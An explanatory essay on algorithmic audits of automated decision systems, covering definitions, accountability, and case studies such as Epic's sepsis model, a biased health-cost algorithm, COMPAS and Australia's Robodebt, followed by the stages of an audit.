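# Algorithmic audits of automated decision systems: why they are needed after deployment and how they are done

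## What is an algorithmic audit of an automated decision system?

An algorithmic audit is a documented examination of an automated decision system against stated criteria. It is done by someone who did not build the system, to hold someone accountable for what the system does. Welfare agencies, employers, banks, hospitals and courts use such systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, an interview, a loan, medical attention or release from custody. People often deal with these systems without noticing. An auditor tries to find out how a system treats people and reports the findings to someone who can act on them. The organisation whose system is audited is called the auditee.

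### Automated decision systems

An automated decision system (ADS) is a machine-based system whose output makes a decision about people or informs the person who makes it. *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (Aránguiz Villagrán, 2022; hereafter the Algorithmic Audit Guide), an Inter-American Development Bank guide for policymakers in Latin America and the Caribbean, sorts these systems into two groups by their degree of autonomy. In the first group, a person uses the output to make the decision, as when a recruiter reads a ranked list of applicants and chooses whom to call. In the second, the system makes the final decision without direct human intervention, as when an online lender's software rejects a small loan application within seconds. The two groups can be hard to separate in practice. A recruiter with four hundred applications and little time may read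 only the first twenty names, in which case the system has in effect rejected everyone ranked lower.

Many of these systems work through a risk score, a number that estimates how likely some event is, such as a borrower's default. Developers start from past cases whose outcome they know. For each former borrower they have some facts (income, debts, missed payments) and a record of whether that person repaid. A learning procedure then searches for the weights on those facts that bring the computed scores as close as possible to what happened. In logistic regression, a common and simple model, the score is

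s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

where the x's are the facts about a person, the w's are the learned weights and b is a constant. The formula turns any weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a new applicant scores 0.18. That is not yet a decision. Someone has to choose a threshold t and a rule, for example "refuse if s is at least t". With t at 0.20 the applicant gets the loan, and with t at 0.15 the same applicant does not, though nothing about the applicant has changed. The learning procedure does not settle where t should lie; that depends on how the lender weighs a bad loan against a good customer turned away. Nor does it correct the records it learns from. Aránguiz Villagrán counts unrepresentative data among the risks of these tools, and a model that fits lopsided records well will carry the imbalance into new decisions.

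### What makes an examination an audit

The general definition of an audit comes from management auditing. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the fourth edition of the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 19011, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the auditee fulfils the audit criteria. These criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence, and they may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. Without them, an examiner can describe a system but has no basis for finding fault with it. Independence is a matter of degree. In the 2018 edition, ISO asked auditors to be independent of the activity they audit "wherever practicable", and accepted that small organisations may not manage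 it fully. ISO wrote the standard for management systems, not algorithms, but allows its use elsewhere if those in charge consider the special competence needed. The Algorithmic Audit Guide takes its definition of an audit from the 2018 edition, and the definition in the 2026 edition is substantially the same.

Two definitions written for AI differ in how much of this they keep. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) require an independent assessment, an identified target, articulated expectations to measure it against, and accountability as the explicit or implicit aim. Assessors count as independent if they are operationally distinct from the engineers who made the system, even if both work for the same company. The target must be specific and ideally connected to a real deployment, so a study of a toy model that researchers trained themselves does not count. A paper that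 measures fairness in the abstract, without aiming to hold anyone accountable, does not count either. Birhane and colleagues found 341 conference papers from 2018 to 2022 that met these criteria.

The book *Auditing AI* (Marquand House Collective, 2026) defines an audit more loosely, as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the core claims, expectations or standards that pertain to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). Including claims is useful because it lets an auditor check a vendor's sales promises. But the definition requires neither independence nor accountability, so it would cover a developer's own careful test before release, which Birhane and colleagues' definition would exclude. The two definitions are probably closer in practice, because Diakopoulos also cites the book for the view that independence is the main issue in choosing who does the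 audit. The stricter definition is still safer for decisions about people, because an agency that could call its supplier's test report an audit would have little reason to commission anything else.

Audits also differ in what they assess. A compliance audit determines whether a system meets a particular rule. A performance audit measures how well the system does its job against some standard of good results. For a system that ranks families for a housing subsidy, a compliance auditor might check whether the agency tells refused families that they can appeal, as the law requires. A performance auditor might estimate how many families in need the ranking leaves out. Aránguiz Villagrán draws the same distinction, citing the auditing principles of INTOSAI, the international organisation of state audit offices, but describes both kinds as measuring a system against standards, so a reader could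 easily miss the difference.

This difference affects what form the result should take. The Algorithmic Audit Guide recommends binary findings, compliant or non-compliant, wherever possible, arguing that graded ratings create grey areas. A binary finding suits a duty to notify people of their right to appeal, but it suits an error rate only after someone has decided how much error is too much. *Independent evaluations*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites one commenter who also wanted yes-or-no audits, because auditors may be liable for false assurance. It adds that where no consensus standard exists, the audit process may have to weigh several factors instead.

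### Accountability as a relation

In political speech, "accountability" can mean almost any official virtue. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European governance, narrows it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, but they must be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from handing out information at will. Bovens also does not accept transparency as a synonym, because an agency can publish every document it has without any forum scrutinising them.

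For an ADS, the actor is the agency or company that uses the system, sometimes together with the supplier. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) models the process with an AI agent as the actor, which receives a request to explain itself, responds, and may incur a sanction. This fits an ADS poorly because a scoring model cannot justify a threshold that an official chose, and a fine has no effect on it. The paper also describes a version that fits better, in which the forum puts its questions about the AI to a responsible party.

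An audit can give the forum facts that it could not get by asking the agency, which may not know how often its system errs or whom the errors harm. The auditor concludes whether the system meets a criterion, but the forum decides whether a failure was excusable and what the agency must now do. Bovens describes the same limit in much older institutions, ombudsmen and many state audit offices, which can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, so they rely on parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency. Diakopoulos likewise holds that the findings of AI audits guarantee nothing until a forum works to understand and apply them. The Algorithmic Audit Guide is inconsistent on this point. Aránguiz Villagrán presents audits in one passage as a way to guarantee that decisions are correct, but rightly concedes in another that they are not enough to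 mitigate a system's impact.

An early case shows how auditors and regulators divide the work. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa recounts the history of SABRE, a booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960 for travel agents. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. The president of American Airlines replied, in essence, that of course the system favoured the company, which had developed it for that reason. The Board eventually banned such "display bias". Although SABRE ranked flights rather than people, the case has every part of the relation that Bovens describes: an airline that had to explain itself, a public body that questioned and judged it, and a ban. The rivals' audit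 supplied the data, but they needed the Board to act on it.

### Audits and neighbouring practices

Policymakers use "audit" and "impact assessment" for several different activities, sometimes interchangeably. *Examining the Black Box*, a 2020 report from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, sorts them into two forms of algorithm audit (bias audits and regulatory inspections) and two forms of algorithmic impact assessment (risk assessments and impact evaluations).

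| Approach | When | Who typically does it | Where the method comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | After deployment | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | Audit studies in social science | *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial face classifiers |
| Regulatory inspection | After deployment, possibly ongoing | Regulators, audit and compliance professionals | Regulatory audits in other fields, such as finance | Draft auditing framework of the UK Information Commissioner's Office |
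| Risk assessment | Before deployment, possibly ongoing | Those who create or commission the system | Environmental and data protection impact assessments | Canadian government's algorithmic impact assessment |
| Impact evaluation | After deployment | Researchers, policymakers | Evaluation of public policies | Stanford study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County |

Deployment is the point from which a system's outputs affect real people, and that includes a pilot.

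A bias audit tests one hypothesis about a system, usually by comparing its inputs with its outputs. The hypothesis tends to concern a protected group, whose members share a trait, such as sex, age or ethnicity, on which the law forbids discrimination. For *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested the face classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of people with a wide range of skin types, and found that the classifiers got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong most often. Because a bias audit is narrow, it can miss other discrimination. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that a system that treats men and women alike may still discriminate on other grounds, and that an algorithm can divide people in new ways that the legal categories don't cover. A regulatory inspection is much broader, examining the code and documents as well as the organisation and staff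 around the system. It therefore needs the auditee's cooperation or a regulator with statutory powers, and in 2020 the Institute knew of few examples.

An impact assessment, in the usual sense, is a forecast of a system's effects. In Canada, for example, officials responsible for an ADS fill in an online questionnaire about the project's motivation, the stakes of the decisions, the vulnerability of the people who use the service and the type of technology. Their answers set a risk level, which determines further requirements. These officials want to run the system, and they answer before it has affected anyone. An auditor, by contrast, did not help build the system and can examine a record of what it did.

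Impact evaluations are harder to classify because, like audits, they examine what has already happened. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing a risk score to the staff who decide whether to investigate a report about a child. Stanford researchers compared outcomes before and after the change. They found that decisions to investigate had become moderately more accurate and decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate, with no large or consistent differences between ethnic or age groups. The comparison shows what changed, but it is an audit only if someone has also specified what the county should have achieved. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports a concern that the study gave the practice legitimacy and encouraged its spread.

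Developer testing and continuous monitoring fall outside this typology. Developer testing can use the same measurements as an audit, but the people who built the system do the measuring. Diakopoulos would call a product team's examination of its own product "evaluation" or "assurance". In continuous monitoring, the operator watches a system's figures week by week and reacts when they drift. Audits can also recur or run continuously, but monitoring differs from them in that the operator need not be independent, state criteria or report to anybody. Monitoring logs are still some of the best evidence an auditor can get.

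According to a definition in NTIA's *Proof of claims and trustworthiness*, certification is the process in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria fixed in advance. The body must first evaluate the system, and an audit may serve as that evaluation. But an audit can also end with a list of failures and no certificate.

### Two ancestries

The word "audit" causes confusion partly because it has two origins. One is discrimination testing. Metaxa explains in the Penn Engineering interview that, from the 1960s, social scientists ran audit studies to see whether American employers and lenders were obeying the new civil rights laws. In the design Kun describes, two closely matched testers who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and the researchers record how the landlord treats each of them. One pair proves little, because the landlord may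 treat the two differently for unrelated reasons. Over many pairs these chance differences even out, and a persistent gap points to the one respect in which the testers differed. Researchers have also done this on paper, using identical job applications under different names.

In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues applied the idea to algorithms. The Ada Lovelace Institute summarises several of their designs. A researcher can write a program that sends many requests to a website and stores the answers, set up fake user accounts that differ in a chosen trait, or recruit real users to do the same work. Like the landlord, the company does not have to agree to take part.

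The other tradition behind algorithmic audits is bookkeeping. Bovens traces accountability to 1085, when William I required England's property holders to report what they owned. By the early twelfth century, the crown ruled through centralised auditing and twice-yearly accounts. Authorities now answer to citizens instead, but financial auditors still have the right to see the books. IT audits grew out of this tradition, and Birhane and colleagues note that auditors inside AI companies draw on practice in finance, aerospace and medical devices. This kind of audit requires records to inspect. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites the accounting scholar Michael Power, who describes an audit as "an active process of making things auditable", in which auditors and organisations negotiate what counts as acceptable evidence and the organisation arranges itself to produce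 it. For an ADS, that evidence means documentation, traceable data and system logs, which many developers regard as optional.

Auditors in the two lines have different access to the system. Metaxa defines an AI audit as a way to understand a system without direct access to its internals, as a discrimination tester does. Such an auditor needs nobody's permission and observes real effects, but can rarely say what inside the system caused them. An auditor with access to the records can trace a disparity to a field in the data or to a threshold, but depends on what the auditee wrote down and agreed, or was required, to hand over. The Algorithmic Audit Guide belongs mostly to the bookkeeping line. Aránguiz Villagrán advises public agencies to use the purchase contract to secure the right to audit and access to the source code and technical documentation.

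## Why audit a system that is already in use, and when?

An agency whose purchase contract gives it the right to audit a system still has to decide when to do so. Aránguiz Villagrán places the algorithmic audit after deployment, when an auditor can compare the system's design with its effects on people. The obvious objection to auditing so late is that the system may already have harmed some of them. The reasons to do it anyway include public bodies' obligations to the people they decide about and the problems that earlier tests cannot find.

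### The accountability case

According to Aránguiz Villagrán, an audit lets a public body check whether it is meeting four goals. The public has a right to know which systems influence their lives, so agencies should list and describe them openly. Agencies should get better at evaluating the systems they build or buy. Third parties should be able to review those systems regularly and identify problems. People should have a meaningful opportunity to respond to the use of a system and, if necessary, dispute it.

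The list comes from a 2018 framework for impact assessments by the AI Now Institute, a US research institute, and some of its items suit an audit better than others. For instance, an auditor can compare the public register of systems with the agency's software contracts and report what is missing, but does not draw up the register. An audit probably does most to improve agencies' ability to judge what they buy. Public bodies that lack the resources to develop a model often buy a general-purpose tool and adapt it. Until someone tests the tool on the agency's own cases, the agency has only the vendor's figures, which are based on other people's cases.

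Disputing a system also requires evidence that individuals cannot collect. A mother who loses a food subsidy may be able to show that the agency got her income wrong, but not that the system makes the same mistake for one seasonal worker in five. Such an error rate would be a reason to withdraw the system, not just to correct her file.

Aránguiz Villagrán warns that without audits, two basic kinds of error can do damage. Errors of inclusion give a benefit to people who do not need it, and errors of exclusion deny it to people who do. Agencies notice wrong inclusions more easily because the payments appear in their accounts, whereas a wrongly rejected family leaves little record beyond the refusal. An agency that watches only its spending may therefore tighten the threshold, which saves money but excludes more families in need. This distinction fits systems that distribute benefits. When a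 system imposes a burden, such as a fraud investigation or a debt notice, wrongly including people is what harms them.

### A population unlike the developer's

Before release, developers usually test a model on past cases that they did not use to train it. This test measures only how well the model would have predicted a particular target, for a particular group of people, in a particular period, with nobody acting on its scores. Any of these conditions can stop holding once the system is in use.

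The people a system is used on may differ from those it was developed on. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US medical records software company, released a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. The model is a form of logistic regression and recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A team at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, including Andrew Wong, later tested the model on the hospital system's own patients. The data covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

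The team measured how well the scores separated these cases from the rest by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic's fact sheet gave values of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The team found 0.63. With an alert at any score of 6 or more, the stays divided as follows:

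| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

About one in eight alerts was correct, and the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Doctors had often acted without it, and it identified sepsis in only 183 stays where the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

Results from one hospital system don't show how well the model works elsewhere. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from other conditions in very sick people. Across external tests, the AUC of this first version has ranged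 from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The top of that range matches Epic's own, so the fact sheet may have been accurate for some hospitals and badly wrong for others. A hospital could only find out whether it was accurate for them by testing the model on its own patients.

### A target that stands in for the real goal

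A model learns to predict the outcome its developers recorded, which may be a poor substitute for what its users care about. Testing the model against that same outcome will not reveal the problem. The best-known demonstration is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial product that US health systems use to choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments.

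The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They linked each score to the patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and costs in the year that the score was meant to predict. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the support programme. It asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

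At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted medical cost, and its scores were well calibrated, meaning that predicted and actual costs agreed in both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, so accurate cost predictions made them look healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference in cost to barriers such as poverty and transport, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system.

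To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a correction. They repeatedly replaced a White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients whom the hospital would put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better prediction target alone would close less of that gap. When the researchers trained new models without race as an input, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% if it predicted chronic illness.

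The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and also found that, at equal scores, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients, with an excess of 48,772. A trial version that predicted a mixture of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The company and the researchers planned to build such changes into a later release. The trial used existing records, so it does not show how many more Black patients later received support.

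Anyone with past scores and diagnoses could have found this fault before the product went on sale by comparing the two. But cost was the industry's accepted measure, and the Society of Actuaries had used it to judge the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one. The case is therefore stronger evidence for having independent auditors test an algorithm against its real goal than for doing so at any particular time.

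Epic's sepsis model had a related weakness. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition that one of the Michigan researchers called imprecise and not clinically meaningful in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who orders them usually suspects an infection already, so a warning based on them comes too late to be of much use. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had undergone tests or treatment.

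### New purposes, and the people who read the scores

Users also apply scores to purposes that the designers did not intend. COMPAS, a product of the US company Northpointe, uses a 137-item questionnaire to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Aránguiz Villagrán cites the company's founder, Tim Brennan, as saying that the aim was to reduce crime, not to determine penalties. Yet when a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis, arrested in 2013, to six years in prison, it had a COMPAS score that rated him highly dangerous. The Loomis case concerned the sentence, so Aránguiz Villagrán goes too far in writing that courts came to use the system to determine guilt. Evidence that supports one use of a score may not support another. A score good enough for offering places in a drug treatment programme could be much too crude for lengthening a prison term.

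How staff use a score also matters, because they may trust it too much. Aránguiz Villagrán reports that judges did not question COMPAS because nobody outside the company knew how it worked, but offers no measurements of their behaviour. Obermeyer and colleagues do have measurements for doctors. Of the patients who entered the support programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health within each score band. Other eligibility rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors' part is uncertain. Still, human review corrected very little of the disparity, even though the doctors saw information from the patients' records.

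Staff can also start to ignore a system's alerts. At Michigan Medicine, the sepsis model flagged 18% of all hospital stays, mostly wrongly, and the research team warned of alert fatigue, in which people who get too many false alarms begin to dismiss the true ones. A developer's accuracy figure does not measure either reaction. Both depend on workload, training and how often the system has been wrong before, so an auditor has to compare the scores with what the staff then did.

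### Versions that change after the test

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. It replaced the regression with a large set of decision trees and let each health system tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at four US health systems on 227,091 hospital visits, using the scores the model had produced live. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites.

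The new version was better at every site, but its results still varied between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set its alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. With each site's threshold set this way, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. An audit of the first version therefore can't establish how well the second works, and once the system has been tuned locally, an audit at one hospital is little help in choosing the threshold at another.

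The older findings still matter because many hospitals still use the first version. Wong and colleagues report that, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were using it in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results appeared. The second version was used by 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was much simpler than these models and did far more documented damage. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to 2010–11, according to the financial regulator APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, says the department compared the income a person had reported with tax office data. It says that if the two differed and the difference remained unexplained, the department averaged the tax office's figure over time and used the result to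 calculate a debt.

An example with invented figures shows the flaw. A student works for half the year, earns A$26,000 and claims no benefits. The student then returns to university, earns nothing, and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the student appears to earn A$1,000 in each. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. The calculated entitlement is then 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$100 a fortnight, and the student receives a demand for 13 × 400 = A$5,200 despite owing nothing. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert witness to the later Royal Commission pointed out that the method assumed stable earnings through the year, which many people on benefits, particularly students, do not have.

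The Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* estimated that Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later statement by the Prime Minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Some people went without food or died by suicide as a result of the scheme, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

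The scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and continued under several names. By the end of 2016 it faced heavy public criticism, but the government persisted until November 2019, when it announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt that involved averaging, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Commission delivered its report, with 57 recommendations, in July 2023. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, and SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

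So the harm continued for years after it was publicly known. The Prime Minister of Australia accuses ministers of dismissing or ignoring concerns that victims, public servants and legal experts raised repeatedly. The accusation is against a rival party's government, but APRA gives the same dates for the criticism and the end of averaging. In Bovens's terms, the critics could ask questions but could not impose consequences or make the ministers answer for the scheme. An audit report would not have given them that power, but it could have given them an early estimate of how many debts were wrong. An auditor with access to the pilot's files might have drawn a few hundred debts at random, asked for the payslips and counted how many debts they supported.

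### Choosing the moment

If a system has not yet caused harm, Aránguiz Villagrán strongly recommends auditing it at the end of a pilot that covers a limited period and group of people. For example, a system that rates families' socioeconomic risk for social benefits should start in a small city rather than a whole region or country. The Algorithmic Audit Guide is less clear about whether every pilot needs an audit. In one passage, the audit follows if the development team's own preliminary evaluation reveals complications. Read literally, this would let the developers decide whether anyone else checks their work, so it is safer to require an audit before expanding any pilot.

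A pilot can also be too small to reveal a rare fault. If a fault affects one family in 1,000, the probability that a pilot of n families contains no case of it is 0.999ⁿ. This is about 61% for 500 families and 5% for 3,000. The calculation assumes that the fault affects families at random. If it mainly affects a minority with few members in the pilot city, even a large pilot may miss it.

Outcomes also take time to appear. Sepsis develops within hours or days, but Obermeyer and colleagues could compare scores with health only once the year in question was over. A bank that predicts default within two years will have little data on actual defaults after three months. An audit that early can be premature, which for Aránguiz Villagrán means that it takes place before anyone can properly assess the possible damage or before important parts of the system are in place. An audit is late if the system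 has already been doing damage for a considerable time. Waiting for complete data makes a late audit more likely, so the acceptable delay should depend on how a mistake affects people. If a system can cut off a family's income, it is better to audit early with partial data and audit again later.

Auditing only sporadically is also a mistake, because an organisation may rely on an audit from the system's first months even though the system or its surroundings have since changed. Aránguiz Villagrán advises periodic audits, especially where social conditions change constantly, the data grow or vary, or the risk of error is high. They become imperative once errors or adverse effects have occurred. The Algorithmic Audit Guide does not set a fixed interval between audits.

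Some evidence suggests that the timing of audits should depend more on changes to a system or its use than on the time since the last audit. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) checked a locally trained copy of the second version of Epic's model every week from March to August 2024 across the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They kept the model unchanged and detected no drift in its performance. Less than six months at one health system is a short test, but the differences between versions and between hospitals were large by comparison. An organisation would do well to commission a new audit whenever it installs a new version, extends the system to another region or group, or begins to use the scores for something else. Regular audits, perhaps once a year, are still useful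 because some changes happen without notice, such as a recession that alters who applies for benefits.

### Does the audit come too late?

Audits can improve future situations but cannot address early damage, as Aránguiz Villagrán concedes. The Australian government could cancel debts and pay compensation, but most of the compensation came years later, and some victims had died. Patients whose sepsis the Epic model missed in 2019 gained nothing from a study in 2021. A critic could reasonably conclude that the money for audits would do more good if it were spent on testing before launch.

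Before launch, a health system can go beyond the developer's figures and test a model on its own patients. Mass General Brigham ran its copy of the sepsis model silently before deciding whether to use it. The model scored patients every 15 minutes during 198,494 hospital visits, and the hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, so no patient was exposed to a false alarm. Dutta and colleagues found AUC values of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three common definitions of sepsis. At one possible threshold, and under the definition they had used to train the model, it caught 82% of cases, and about one in nine flagged visits was a true case.

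A silent run has an advantage over an audit of a live system because the scores cannot influence the outcomes. Wong and colleagues point out that live alerts may prompt doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Their definition of sepsis relied on such orders, so the model could have helped create the cases it appeared to predict. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, which makes a large distortion unlikely. The definition also left out patients with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated, and many audits have a similar problem with missing outcomes.

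But a silent run cannot show whether nurses would act on the alerts or learn to ignore them, and an impact assessment can only forecast it. Different faults become visible at different times:

| Fault | When someone could first detect it |
|---|---|
| The population differs from the developer's | In a silent run on the user's own cases |
| The target is a poor substitute for the goal | Before launch, if someone compares past scores with the real goal |
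| Staff trust the scores too much or ignore them | In a pilot with real decisions |
| Users put the scores to a new purpose | When the new use begins |
| An update changes the system's behaviour | With each new version, first in a silent run |
| The population changes over time | During use |

The objection is therefore a good reason to check a system before launch, but a poor argument against also auditing it afterwards. Silent runs and impact assessments can remove some faults before anyone gets hurt, and a pilot limits how many people the remaining faults affect. An audit in one place can also help protect people elsewhere. The Michigan study was too late for the patients in it, but any hospital that had not yet switched the model on could read the results first. Where a single error can kill someone or take away years of their freedom, even a pilot puts people at risk, and Aránguiz Villagrán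 accepts that in some cases the agency should not introduce the system at all.

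## What are the stages of an audit?

The Algorithmic Audit Guide divides an audit into six stages: defining the scope, mapping stakeholders, collecting documents, testing, analysing the results, and post-audit work. Matías Aránguiz Villagrán, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, wrote the guide, which is part of the toolkit of fAIr LAC, the Inter-American Development Bank's initiative on responsible AI. The toolkit also includes handbooks for project directors and data scientists, ethical self-assessments, and the final report of a completed audit.

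The stages do not always follow in this order, and an auditor who finds early that a system is unworkable can skip the later ones. Aránguiz Villagrán's guide mostly lists the tasks of each stage without describing them. Most of the detail is in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), on which the guide's stages are modelled. That paper sets out a procedure for a company's own auditors to follow while a product is still in development. All but one of the researchers worked at Google.

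Aránguiz Villagrán's example of a pilot system that rates families' socioeconomic risk in a small city can show how the stages fit together. The details below are invented. The law grants a monthly food benefit to families whose income over the past 12 months is below a limit. The system estimates each family's risk of poverty from its size, address and registered wages, and awards the benefit if the score reaches a threshold. In six months, 3,000 families applied; 1,200 received the benefit and 1,800 did not. The agency wants to extend the system to the whole region and has commissioned an audit first.

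### Defining the scope

The auditor starts scoping with the product requirements document, which records what the agency asked the developers to build. The other scoping tasks in the Algorithmic Audit Guide are to review the principles behind the design, study similar systems elsewhere and assess the system's social impact. Raji and colleagues aim to clarify the audit's purpose at this stage, with as little interaction with the system as possible. Their auditors produce a social impact assessment and an ethical review of who the system is likely to affect and how. The reviewers should include independent experts and members of marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. One way to bring out such assumptions is to ask people for a first opinion and then whether they might later have reason to regret it.

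The city's requirements document specifies a system that finds "families at risk of poverty", but the law sets an income limit. A family can qualify by its score but not under the law, or the reverse, so the auditor has to decide which standard counts as correct. The guide's four scoping tasks don't include writing down the audit criteria, although every later finding depends on them. A usable scope for this audit would name the software version, the six months of applications and a criterion such as "in no group of applicants may more than 10% of refusals be wrong under the law". It would also cover the caseworkers who handle the scores.

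This stage fails if the scope leaves out the part of the system that causes the harm. An auditee that fears the result may offer the software for inspection but not the records of refused families. The stage also fails if someone chooses the criteria after seeing the results, since almost any system can meet a standard written to fit it.

### Rating how critical the system is

How much effort the audit deserves depends on what Aránguiz Villagrán calls criticality, which combines the system's importance with its risk. Importance is the role that the system plays. Some systems assign rights or subsidies directly, some supply information to other systems, and some operate in sensitive areas such as health, defence or prisons. Risk is the possibility that errors will harm people, and it has three elements:

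- The probability of damage, which Aránguiz Villagrán would usually measure by how often the system is wrong.
- The depth of the impact. The most serious errors damage someone's life, freedom or property, or take away a public service that the person needs to survive.
- The distribution of the errors, meaning whether some groups suffer more of them than others.

The benefit system is important because it allocates aid directly, and it is more important if the city's schools also use its scores to decide who gets free meals. The depth is considerable because a family wrongly refused aid may go short of food. The other two elements are harder to rate before testing, because the agency has at best the developer's accuracy figure, and a single figure for all families gives no information about distribution.

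The more critical a system is, the more documentation and the stronger precautions it needs. Aránguiz Villagrán gives the example of a very inaccurate system that directly affects a group's wellbeing, which would be too risky to use at all. The guide has no scale for combining the elements, so two auditors could rate the same system differently. It also summarises the European Union's four risk levels, from unacceptable to minimal, but these depend mainly on the type of application. Two benefit systems could fall in the same EU level even if one spread its errors evenly and the other made nearly all of them on migrants. A criticality rating can distinguish the two systems only once someone has measured the errors, so the first rating should be provisional and lean towards caution.

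### Mapping the stakeholders

At this stage, Aránguiz Villagrán asks auditors to prepare questions, interview the team and organise the transcripts. The guide lists ten roles an average organisation might have, from the chief information officer to the data engineer and the legal director. Raji and colleagues also want a record of who contributed what, and a map of how the product came about. They value the interviews because decisions in a large project can each be sensible but cause trouble when combined. They advise interviewers to pay attention to what the project's metrics leave out.

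At this stage auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from safety engineering. They list the foreseeable ways the system could fail and their consequences, then rank the failures to decide what to test. Raji and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm takes up staff time and may separate a family that could have recovered, while a missed case may leave a child injured or dead.

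In the city, a data engineer tells the auditor that the system reads only the last three months of wages, because older records arrive in a different format. A caseworker has noticed that the system refuses farm workers just after the harvest, when their recent wages are high, although most of them earn little over the year. Neither knew about the other's observation until the auditor combined the two accounts and added "refuses seasonal workers in need" to the list of possible failures.

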